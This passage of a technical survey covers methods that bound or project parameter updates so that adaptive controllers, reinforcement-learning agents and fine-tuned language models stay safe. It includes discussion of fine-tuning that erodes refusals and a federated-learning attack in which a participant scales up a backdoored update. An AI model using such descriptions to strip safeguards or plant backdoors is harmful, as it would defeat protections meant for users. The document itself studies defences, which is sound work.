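and Lavretsky and colleagues prove that this is never positive if θ* is in the inner set. Projection thus leaves the stability argument intact and also keeps the estimate bounded, provided that it starts inside the outer set. *Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2012) states its projection theorem under the same two conditions.

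The bound on the estimates is valuable because drift is a known problem of gradient-based estimation (*Constrained Parameter Update Law for Adaptive Control*, 2025). Naik, Kumar and Ydstie (1991) showed that projection alone makes a controller robust to bounded disturbances and small errors in the model of the machine (*Robust continuous time adaptive control by parameter projection*). Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues (2017) calculated in advance how much delay in the control signal a controller with projection can tolerate (*Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible*).

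All this depends on the set containing the true parameter value. If a is 3.5 in the example, projection holds the estimate at 2, and y grows by 50 per cent at every step. If there were no noise, the controller would have found the right value after one step without projection.

The set also contains unsafe estimates. If a is 1.5 and the estimate stays at 0.2, which is well within the range from 0 to 2, y grows by 30 per cent per step. The stability proof relies on an update rule that keeps correcting the estimate, so it doesn't cover an attacker or a faulty learning algorithm that keeps the estimate at an unsafe value in the set. A certified region protects against both because every parameter vector in it passes the test.

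With neural networks, it is also unclear what the set should contain, since the weights don't correspond to physical quantities with known ranges. Gardenswartz, Fallin and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Indirect Influencing and Control on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks*, let the user choose the set and define the "true" weights as the best ones inside it. They write that finding a set for a given accuracy "remains an open challenge". Their theorem guarantees that the control error shrinks to within a bound that depends partly on how well the network can approximate the unknown dynamics. It also assumes that the training loss is strictly convex over the set. That is hard to satisfy for a large set, because swapping two hidden units gives different but equally good weights, with the network's function unchanged.

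### Deriving the limit from the collision to be avoided

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, start from the harm to be avoided and derive which parameters are permitted. They consider ReLU networks, which divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear formula u = Kx + b in each, where x is the state of, for example, a robot and u is the control action.

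Their program divides the possible states into cells and the possible coefficients K and b into ranges. For each combination of cell and range, it computes a set containing every state the robot could reach in one step. For example, if a robot is between 2 and 3 metres from a wall, a range of controllers that moves it forward by at most 1 metre keeps it clear of the wall. A range that moves it forward by 1 to 4 metres might cause a crash, so the program rules out that range for that cell.

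A robot can avoid the wall now and still be unable to avoid it later, so the program has to check more than one step. It first marks a cell as unsafe if every range of controllers might lead from it to an obstacle. It then marks cells from which every range might lead to a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. Every remaining cell has at least one range that keeps the robot among the remaining cells. A controller that uses such a range in each cell never hits an obstacle.

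Sun and Shoukry train a small network for each cell and project its final layer so that all its formulas within the cell have coefficients in the chosen range. Among the weights that meet this requirement, the projection selects those that minimize an upper bound on the change in the control action. Because the hidden layers stay fixed, the projection is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. If further training changes the hidden layers, the final layer has to be projected again.

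The limit applies to the coefficients of the function, not directly to the weights. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways therefore both pass or both fail, which a norm ball around one set of weights cannot ensure.

In simulation, projected networks with only four hidden units per cell steered a wheeled robot around obstacles, even from difficult starting positions. Sun and Shoukry also trained three larger networks by ordinary imitation of the same expert, and for each they found starting positions that led to a collision. A small physical car with a projected controller completed several laps of a track without leaving it. For that test, they allowed for error in their model of the car up to a stated bound, and the proof holds only if the actual error stays within that bound.

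The projection guarantees that the robot avoids obstacles but not that it reaches its goal, which depended on training and needs a separate check. The method also becomes much slower as the number of state variables grows. In a test on simple linear systems, the main computations took about a second with two variables and 2.8 hours with ten.

### Labelling dangerous actions

*SafeAdapt* needs less knowledge of the machine. It applies to an agent that has learned one task by trial and error and then has to learn another without becoming unsafe on the first. The developer supplies a function U(s, a) instead of a full model of the environment. The function equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. On a frozen lake, for example, U is 1 for walking towards an adjacent hole, and also for walking past the hole if the agent might slip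 sideways.

A state is safety-critical if at least one available action has the label 1. The agent passes the test if, in every such state, the action it rates highest is safe. Unlike a fixed set of test images, the states an agent visits depend on its behaviour, so an update can lead it into states that an earlier test never covered. This test avoids that problem by listing all the critical states in advance, whether or not the agent currently visits them.

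The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, so that a program can list all the critical states.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original agent passes the test with enough probability on safe actions.
- In use, the agent always takes its highest-rated action.

The second assumption makes a one-step label sufficient. If every state the agent can reach offers a safe action and the agent always takes one, it never enters an unsafe state. But a car going too fast to stop before a wall has no safe action left, even though the crash is several steps away. Sun and Shoukry's repeated marking identifies such states, but here the developer has to exclude them. To handle hazards that take several steps to develop, *SafeAdapt* suggests deriving the labels from a shield, a filter that blocks dangerous actions while an agent runs.

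Meeting the third assumption may require extra training. In the experiments, the original agents trained further on the safe actions until they chose safely in every critical state.

### From probabilities to a safe choice

The search for a large box again requires a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no test, and *SafeAdapt* uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. A softmax turns the scores z into probabilities proportional to e^(z/τ). Lowering the temperature τ gives the top actions more of the probability without changing how the actions are ranked.

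If k actions are safe and their total probability is above k/(1 + k), the most likely action is one of them. For example, with k = 3 the threshold is 0.75. If the three safe actions have a total probability above 0.75, at least one has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe actions together have less than 0.25, so none of them can be the most likely.

A total below the threshold does not always show whether the agent's choice is safe. Suppose three safe actions have probabilities 0.70, 0.02 and 0.02, and one unsafe action has 0.26. The agent chooses a safe action. If the safe actions instead have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, their total is still 0.74, but the agent chooses the unsafe action. With these four actions, only a total below 0.5 proves that the choice is unsafe. The paper's Proposition 1, as printed, treats every total at or below the threshold as unsafe, which contradicts the paper's own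 counterexample.

The total can rise even as the agent's decision gets worse. In one of the paper's examples, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, so the total is 0.60 and the agent chooses a safe action. Changing the probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the total to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the top choice. Training the agent only to increase the total could therefore make it unsafe, but requiring the total to stay above the threshold prevents this.

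The program applies one threshold to all critical states, set by the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If that number is three, a state with only one safe action must also reach 0.75, although 0.5 would be enough. This extra strictness can shrink the box.

Interval bound propagation then certifies a box around the original agent's parameters. Every agent with parameters in the box exceeds the threshold in every critical state. After every training step on the new task, the program clamps each parameter to its range in the box, as in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method. The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training agents.

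### A hard limit against a penalty

*SafeAdapt* reports experiments in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes move between the old task and the new one. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions also change. The comparison included an unrestricted agent and one restricted only by the EWC penalty on changes to important weights. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and both safety metrics are measured on the old task.

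| Environment | Agent | Critical states with a safe choice | Episodes without a violation | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Clamped to the box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
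| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | Clamped to the box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The clamped agents stayed safe on the old task, as the theorem guarantees, and did as well as the unrestricted agents on the new one. Their reward on the old task could still drop, and in Poisoned Apple it fell by more than half, because the certificate covers only whether they avoid poison, not whether they collect apples.

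The two safety measures can differ widely for the same agent. In Frozen Lake, agents scored 0.88 on critical states but avoided the holes in only one episode in ten. An agent that chooses wrongly in one of eight critical states scores 0.88, yet it falls into a hole in every episode if that state is on its usual route. These agents would have met a specification that required safe choices in 85 per cent of critical states.

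The opposite happened in Poisoned Apple, where the unrestricted and EWC agents would have chosen unsafe actions in some critical states, but every episode was safe because their routes avoided those states. Checking only the episodes would have missed this fault, just as ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. The fault could appear later if the agent started from a different square or another update changed its route.

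As the Frozen Lake grid grew from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8, the EWC agents' score on critical states rose from 0.67 to 0.79, but their share of safe episodes fell from 0.30 to 0.12. A developer who wants protection from any starting point therefore has good reason to require a safe choice in every critical state. This requirement makes the box smaller, because the certificate has to cover states that the agent may never visit.

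On the largest grid, the clamped agents had a success rate of 0.88 on the new task, compared with 1.00 for the others.

EWC failed to preserve safety partly because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose moving a weight by a distance x adds 10x to the reward and 50x² to the penalty. Training then moves the weight by 0.1. If the reward rises to 100x, training moves it by 1. With a clamp at 0.1, the weight moves by 0.1 in both cases.

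However, the experiments don't isolate this difference. They used one penalty strength, and EWC estimated which weights mattered from states in the original training, whereas the box accounted for every critical state. Some of EWC's failures may therefore come from missing information rather than from the soft penalty. A fairer comparison would give EWC the same critical states and test a range of penalty strengths.

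The labels also allow a simpler safeguard. If a program can compute U while the agent is running, it can filter unsafe actions out of the agent's options, whatever the parameters are. *SafeAdapt* objects that this depends on a run-time mechanism and may hide the fact that the agent has forgotten how to behave safely. The certified box is therefore most useful when the developer has the labels during development but the deployed agent doesn't, or as a backup in case the filter fails.

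### Hazards outside the certificate

The guarantee covers only the hazards of the old task. If the new task has a hole where the old one had solid ice, the guarantee does not prevent the agent from walking into it, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to fall in several times before it learns to avoid the hole.

The certificate can even force a harmful choice. For example, a corridor might have a hole on the left in the old task and on the right in the new one. If the input doesn't indicate the task, every agent in the box must go right, because that was safe in the old task. It then falls into the new hole. The Frozen Lake agents avoid this conflict because their input includes a task number, so they can behave differently in each task. An agent in the real world can't rely on having such a label, and the developer would have to compute a new region when the hazards change.

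The guarantee also depends on the fourth assumption, that the agent chooses actions greedily. PPO normally explores by picking actions at random according to their probabilities. With three safe actions, the certificate allows the unsafe ones a combined probability of almost 25 per cent. If the agent drew from those probabilities in ten critical states, its chance of taking at least one unsafe action could be as high as 94 per cent. An agent that keeps exploring while working on the old task is therefore not protected, even if its parameters stay inside the box.

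Finally, the program has to list every critical state. This is easy on a 4 × 4 lake with 16 squares, but the number of states grows quickly with the detail in the agent's input. If a 5 × 5 grid contains the agent and each other square holds a safe apple, a poisoned apple or nothing, there are about seven trillion possible arrangements. The Poisoned Apple certificate covers only the critical arrangements of the old task. *SafeAdapt* leaves continuous states to future work. Sun and Shoukry's cells cover them, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Text is formally a finite state space, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to list.

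## Constraining the fine-tuning of language models

Nobody appears to have proved that a full text-generating model keeps refusing harmful requests throughout some region of its weights. Developers who want to preserve a language model's safeguards during fine-tuning therefore rely on methods without such a proof. Most of these methods restrict an update's direction, not just its size, because a small update can do more damage than a large one. They estimate which directions are safe, then remove or shrink the rest of the update.

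SafeLoRA and CSULoRA base the estimate on the changes that safety training made to the weights, while null-space methods base it on the model's internal response to harmful prompts.

### SafeLoRA

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces the aligned model. SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the difference between the two. For each layer, it computes

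V = W_aligned − W_base

and treats the directions in V as safe for later updates. The user fine-tunes the aligned model with an ordinary low-rank adapter. SafeLoRA then projects each layer's update onto the subspace that V defines and compares the result with the original update. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* explains, it uses the projected version only if the similarity between the two is below a threshold. The method needs no data or further training, only the two sets of weights.

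For example, suppose a layer has two outputs and alignment training changed only the weights of the first. The projection matrix P then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so PΔW keeps the first row of an update and sets the second to zero. If the first row has length 0.6 and the second 0.8, the whole update has length 1, the projected update has length 0.6, and the cosine similarity between them is also 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA would leave the update unchanged, although most of it lies outside the subspace.

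The threshold creates a sharp jump. A layer with a similarity of 0.51 keeps its whole update, while one with a similarity of 0.49 loses the component outside the subspace, which is the larger part of the update.

In a real model, V usually contains at least a small change in every direction, so projecting onto all of them equally would leave every update unchanged. A practical method has to favour the strongest directions, and the number of directions it keeps determines how much of the update remains.

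A subspace that contains V also contains −V, and the update −V turns the aligned model back into the base model. Projection would leave that update almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce it, but staying in the subspace is clearly not enough to keep a model safe. Limiting the size of the update would help, because it could stop the model long before it got back to the base weights.

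SafeLoRA works on a finished adapter, so a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply it before loading each adapter, but someone who downloads the weights can skip it.

### Safety gains and their cost

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested SafeLoRA after fine-tuning four small models on harmless data for four tasks: school mathematics, science questions that call for reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension. It measured safety by using another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the models' answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without SafeLoRA, for some of the 16 combinations of model and task. All figures are percentages.

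| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-1B, science reasoning | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-8B, science reasoning | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-8B, science reasoning | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
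| Qwen-4B, multiple choice | 86.9 | 85.9 | 48.7 | 5.8 |

SafeLoRA reduced the share of harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations, in one case by only 0.02 points, and increased it in the other five. Accuracy also fell in 11, usually by less than two points, though Llama-1B lost eight points on science reasoning.

The largest apparent safety gain, for Qwen-4B on multiple choice, may have little to do with safety. After training on one-letter answers, the model answered almost everything with one letter, including requests for help with crimes. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a crime. SafeLoRA made such replies less common, so much of the improvement in the score probably came from the model writing sentences again.

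The choice of test prompts also affected whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model more harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. In many runs, the share of harmful answers rose during the first one or two passes through the data and later fell, so a developer who stopped early would see a larger problem than one who trained to the end.

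The loss of accuracy can be greater when the training data contains unsafe examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on mathematics problems with some unsafe examples mixed in. Ordinary adapter training raised the model's accuracy from 49.0 to 66.4 per cent and its rate of harmful answers from 4.8 to 30.0 per cent. SafeLoRA cut the harmful rate to 10.4 per cent, but accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent, which kept only 1.4 points of the 17.4-point gain.

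### CSULoRA

CSULoRA replaces SafeLoRA's threshold with gradual shrinking. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the same difference V but look at both sides of each weight matrix, meaning the input directions it responds to and the output directions it writes to. On each side, they keep enough of V's strongest directions to account for 95 per cent of its squared length. This gives a projection matrix P_L for the outputs and another, P_R, for the inputs, which divide an update into four parts:

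- P_L ΔW P_R, which overlaps with V's directions on both sides.
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), which overlaps only on the output side.
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, which overlaps only on the input side.
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), which overlaps on neither.

CSULoRA keeps the first part unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

1 / (1 + E / E_ref),

where E is the squared Frobenius norm of the part in question. E_ref is the squared norm of the first part plus 5 per cent of the squared norm of the whole update. The formula comes from an optimization problem that trades closeness to the original update against a penalty on the last three parts. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

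Suppose that 10 per cent of an update's squared length lies along the chosen output directions and, independently, 10 per cent lies along the chosen input directions. Then 1 per cent lies along both, 9 per cent along only the output directions, 9 per cent along only the input directions and 81 per cent along neither, and E_ref is 6 per cent. CSULoRA keeps the first part unchanged, multiplies each of the two mixed parts by 0.4 and multiplies the last by 0.07. The corrected update has about a fifth of its original length.

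To test the method, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a required length or format. One in 20 training examples was unsafe. The table gives each model's score on an instruction-following test and the share of harmful requests it did not refuse.

| Model | Version | Instruction following (%) | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
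|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before fine-tuning | 73.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeLoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | LoRA | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SafeLoRA | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CSULoRA | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. On Llama, it kept about 60 per cent of the improvement in instruction following, and on Gemma it scored slightly higher than the ordinary adapter. Scores on a separate science test hardly changed. At its default threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but failed on Llama. At a lower threshold of 0.35, it projected so few parts of the model that the result barely differed from an ordinary adapter.

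These results are promising but narrow. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which they acknowledge cannot measure how harmful an answer is. For example, an answer that calls a request illegal and then fulfils it could count as a refusal. The task may also have suited the method, because alignment training teaches models to follow instructions. An update that improves instruction following therefore probably overlaps with V more than one that teaches, say, chemistry.

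Some of the safety gain may come from making the update smaller. None of the seven comparison versions in the experiment tests this by rescaling the ordinary adapter to the same length as the corrected one without changing its direction. If the model refused as often with the rescaled adapter as with the corrected one, the alignment directions would have contributed little to the gain.

CSULoRA does not limit the size of an update, because how much it shrinks each part depends only on the parts' relative sizes. If an adapter is ten times larger, its corrected version is also ten times larger. CSULoRA also never multiplies a part by less than 1/21, so it never removes even the most suspect part completely.

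### Null-space methods

A null-space method is designed to keep the model's response to harmful prompts unchanged. If a layer takes three numbers as input and the third is always zero for harmful prompts, an update that changes only the weights on the third number has no effect on the layer's output for those prompts, whatever its size. The method therefore turns an update row such as (2, −1, 4) into (0, 0, 4).

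Let the columns of X be the vectors that a layer receives when the original model processes a set of harmful prompts. To keep the layer's output on X unchanged, the update must satisfy ΔW·X = 0. GuardSpace, a method by Zhang and colleagues, calculates XXᵀ, finds the directions that it maps to zero, and builds a projection matrix P from them. The adapter then contributes BAP to the layer instead of BA. Because the projection is part of the adapter at every training step, no values of A and B can change the layer's output on X.

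If every changed layer meets this condition exactly, the whole network is guaranteed to give the same output as before for every prompt in the set, however large the updates are. The first changed layer's output stays the same, so the next one receives the same input and also gives the same output, and so on to the end.

The method fixes the outputs only at the tokens that the program used to compute X. If those were the tokens of the prompts, the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply stay the same, but those for later tokens can change. Adding a sentence to a prompt can also produce vectors outside the protected set. How well the method works on unfamiliar prompts depends on how closely they resemble the prompts used to compute X.

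There may also be no direction in which XXᵀ is exactly zero. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take vectors of 4,096 numbers as input, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each would produce 5,200 vectors, which is generally enough to use every direction. A program then has to treat rarely used directions as unused, as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* does with an explicit threshold. The model's response to harmful prompts is then only approximately constant, and the size of the update matters again, because doubling it doubles the error in the layer's output.

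GuardSpace also initializes the adapter from the parts of each weight matrix that contribute least to the response to harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with unsafe examples.

| Version | Harmful answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary adapter | 56.0 | 23.8 |
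| Special starting point only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projection only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projection provides nearly all the protection, and in this experiment it barely reduced accuracy. The rate of harmful answers stayed below 4 per cent even when a fifth of the training examples were unsafe. As expected, a small protected set gave less protection: 24.8 per cent of answers were harmful with 120 prompts in the set, compared with 4 to 6 per cent with more than about 220. On Gemma-2-9B, the method kept harmful answers to 2.8 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 77.2 per cent before fine-tuning to 70.2. Ordinary adapter training lowered it to 69.8, so the projection probably did not cause the drop.

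### Whether safety has directions of its own

All these methods assume that a model's safeguards depend on directions that a program can separate from the rest. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace "only a proxy" and warn that it may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other things the model learned. V includes all the changes between the base model and the aligned one, including those from training in conversation and instruction following, so its strongest directions may reflect style more than refusal.

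A deeper objection is that separate safety directions may not exist. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite a 2025 case study, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, as questioning whether a linear boundary can separate safety from other behaviour in either the weights or the activations. If useful and harmful changes share directions, any projection that removes the harmful change also removes part of the useful one. For example, if a useful update and a harmful one are 30 degrees apart, removing everything along the harmful direction halves the useful update's length.

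The experiments don't settle whether the directions are exclusive to safety. CSULoRA and GuardSpace show that some projections can prevent a large drop in refusals while only slightly reducing performance on particular tasks, which would be surprising if the directions carried no information about safety. But a direction can be useful for preserving refusals and still matter for other tasks. The loss in performance should then depend on how much the new task overlaps with that direction, and SafeLoRA's results do vary widely between tasks.

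### The curvature argument

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that avoiding the sensitive directions at the start of training is not enough, because training bends towards them later. If θ₀ is the original model and g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time t the model has moved by

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. The first term can be at right angles to every sensitive direction while the second is not.

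A model with two parameters shows how this happens. Suppose x affects only the new task, s affects safety, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xs. At the start, changing s does not affect the loss, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, raising s also lowers the loss, so training begins to raise s. After time t, x is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to s², it grows in proportion to t⁴, so it is hard to notice at first, but doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

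The paper presents this growth as inevitable under three conditions: a few directions account for most of the model's sensitivity, the first gradient has almost no component along them, and the curvature term has a large enough component along them. Its experiments support the first condition. They don't measure the curvature term, because calculating it requires too much computation for a language model.

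The proof also has a gap. The lower bound on the damage is a term proportional to t⁴ minus an error that may be proportional to t³. For small t, such an error is larger than the t⁴ term. If both constants are 1 and t is 0.1, the bound is 0.0001 minus 0.001, which is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove that it must occur. In the paper's own tests, Llama-3.2-3B was no more harmful after adapter training on dialogue summaries or mathematics than before.

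### Whether projection at every step is enough

The theorem describes ordinary training, without projection. In the example with x and s, a program that sets the change in s to zero at every step keeps s at zero, because it removes the curvature term along with everything else in that direction. The theorem's argument therefore does not apply to training that projects out a fixed set of sensitive directions at every step.

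*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* has a reply, which is that the sensitive directions themselves rotate as the model moves, so the projection has to keep up with them. This is a reasonable concern, but the paper's own approximation suggests that it is minor near the original model. There, the loss of safety after an update u is

½·uᵀFu + an error of at most C‖u‖³,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, holds the original model's sensitivities and C is a constant. If projection keeps u out of the sensitive directions of F, the first term stays small. What remains is mainly the cubic error, which includes the effect of rotation. An update ten times as long can have an error a thousand times as large.

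This is a good reason to limit both size and direction. The projection prevents damage close to the original model, and the size limit keeps the model close enough for the projection to remain valid. A single limit on uᵀFu would do both, allowing only short movements in sensitive directions and longer ones elsewhere, but F is difficult to estimate well enough. With sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, a limit of 0.01 would allow a movement of up to 0.01 in the first direction and up to 1 in the second.

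*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tested a score of this type on finished updates. The score distinguished most harmful training datasets from benign ones when training changed all the weights, but not when training used adapters. The score quadruples when an update doubles in length, so some of its success may reflect the update's size rather than its direction.

GuardSpace uses a fixed projection, whose matrix P comes from the original model and never changes. In a test over eight passes through the training data, the share of successful attacks stayed close to its starting level with the projection, but rose above 20 per cent after six or seven passes without it. This is direct evidence against the claim that such a projection offers only temporary protection, though the test doesn't show what would happen after a much longer run or with a larger change to the model.

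The optimizer can also undo the projection. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* projects the gradient onto a subspace before each step. This keeps plain gradient steps in the subspace, but not AdamW steps, because AdamW rescales each entry separately. If the allowed direction is (1, 0.1), AdamW can turn a projected gradient of (1, 0.1) into a step close to (1, 1), which is outside the subspace. To prevent this, a training program can project the actual change in the weights after each step or, as in GuardSpace, build the projection into the adapter.

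### When a smaller update does broader harm

Training a model to behave badly on one subject can make it behave badly on others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In one test in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, another model rated Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original model's answers averaged 1.11. After full fine-tuning on mathematics problems the average was 1.38, and after training on bad medical advice it was 3.65, although most of the requests had nothing to do with medicine.

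A norm limit could make this worse if the broad change in behaviour needs a shorter update than the narrow one. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both initially zero, and its tendency to give bad advice is 3a + b on medical questions and 3a on all others. Training on bad medical advice raises the tendency on medical questions to 1. Setting b to 1 would achieve this without affecting other subjects, but the update would have length 1. The shortest update that achieves it sets a to 0.3 and b to 0.1. Its length is only 0.32, but it raises the tendency on all other subjects to 0.9.

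A limit of 0.5 would then exclude the narrow solution and allow the broad one. Training under that limit would still reach its target, but by making the model worse at everything. Whether language models behave like this depends on the lengths of the two kinds of update, which the experiments on bad medical advice didn't compare. A developer could compare them by training two models until both give bad medical advice equally often. One would train on the bad advice alone, and the other would also train on good answers about other subjects, so that it learns to give bad advice only on medicine.

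The same reasoning applies to useful training. If a company wants its model to be blunt with programmers, the smallest update that achieves this may make it blunt with everyone. Training on examples of the behaviour that should stay the same addresses this more directly than tightening the norm bound.

### Constraining activations as well as weights

Because the aim is to preserve behaviour, some methods constrain what happens inside the model as it runs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argues that neither weights nor activations are sufficient on their own. When both change a little, the change in a layer's output, before its activation function, is approximately

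W₀·Δh + ΔW·h₀,

where h₀ is the layer's original input and Δh is the change in that input. Limiting ΔW leaves the first term free, and limiting Δh leaves the second free.

The two changes in the formula are linked, because the input to a layer can change for a given prompt only if some earlier weight has changed. If an exact projection covers every changed layer, Δh is zero for the protected prompts and an activation constraint adds nothing. The argument for an activation constraint is stronger when the projection is approximate or covers only some of the weights. The paper derives its projection for one matrix in each block of the network, so changes to other matrices could still alter the inputs to that matrix.

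The method constrains activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The method identifies features linked to refusal. During fine-tuning, it regularly runs harmful prompts through the model and penalizes any change in those features, but unlike the projection, the penalty sets no hard limit.

Over three tasks, the combined method reduced the average share of harmful answers from 52.5 to 10.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B and from 64.5 to 24.2 per cent for Mistral-7B, with accuracy almost unchanged. Each constraint also helped alone, but the combination worked best. The combined method was less effective at higher learning rates, which move the weights faster. As the learning rate rose, harmful answers increased from about 35 to 68 per cent, compared with 53 to 80 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.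 This is expected of a fixed projection without a size limit, though the soft penalty may also have contributed.

Comparing these figures with GuardSpace's would be misleading. Both papers tested the *AsFT* method on Llama-2-7B with the same set of mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues reported 14.4 per cent harmful answers and an accuracy of 26.0 per cent, while *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* reported 20.3 and 57.4 per cent. Because the results for the same method differ so much, only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

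### Bounding the outputs

A developer can also limit how far the model's output probabilities move, for example by capping the KL divergence between the updated model and the original. Reinforcement learning often uses such a limit to keep training stable. Unlike a norm bound, it does not restrict weight changes that leave these probabilities the same.

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the updated model writes. A cap of 0.01 per token therefore allows a total of 5 nats over 500 tokens (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). With that total, the updated model could always give an answer that the original model gave with a probability of only 0.67 per cent, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.0067 is about 5. A type of harmful answer that the original model gave once in 10,000 attempts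 could make up about 61 per cent of the updated model's answers.

To keep the probability of that harmful answer below 1 per cent, the limit for the whole reply would have to be about 0.036 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token. Many useful updates would exceed this limit on ordinary questions, where the developer wants the answers to change.

A cap on every token is also stricter than a cap on the average. An average of 0.01 nats over 500 tokens allows a total of 5 nats, all of which can fall on the first token, which often determines whether the reply is a refusal. If each token is capped at 0.01 nats, the probability of a first token that starts a harmful answer can rise from 1 per cent to only about 2.7 per cent, and the rest of the change would have to accumulate gradually over the reply.

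Training can encourage an updated model to stay within a limit on its divergence from the original model, but a program can enforce the limit by running both models and blending their next-token probabilities. If the updated model's divergence at some token is 0.05, a blend of 20 per cent updated and 80 per cent original has a divergence of at most 0.01. This works for any prompt and any update, without a sensitivity bound. It roughly doubles the computation and weakens the effect of the new training wherever the two models disagree.

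Most training programs measure the divergence only on the prompts they train on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* points out that safety depends on the divergence on a different set of prompts, those that test the safeguards. Ideally, a program would limit the divergence tightly on harmful prompts and loosely elsewhere, but it can do this only if it can reliably recognize a harmful prompt.

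## Limiting what each contributor can change in shared training

A server that runs federated learning has much less information about an update than a company that fine-tunes its own model. It has no access to the data behind the update, it may have no list of harmful inputs on which to protect the model's behavior, and secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from it. Methods that separate safe directions from unsafe ones need this information, but limiting the length of each update doesn't. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes such limits as widely adopted in industrial systems.

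### Stopping one participant from replacing the model

Suppose a server averages updates from 100 participants with equal weight, and one participant is an attacker who has prepared a backdoored model at a distance of 5 from the current one. If the attacker sent the difference between the two models as its update, averaging would remove 99 per cent of its effect. The attacker therefore multiplies the difference by 100 and sends an update of length 500. Honest updates are small once training has nearly converged, so the new model is almost identical to the backdoored one.

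In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested a simple defence against this attack. The server divides each update Δ by

max(1, ‖Δ‖₂ / M)

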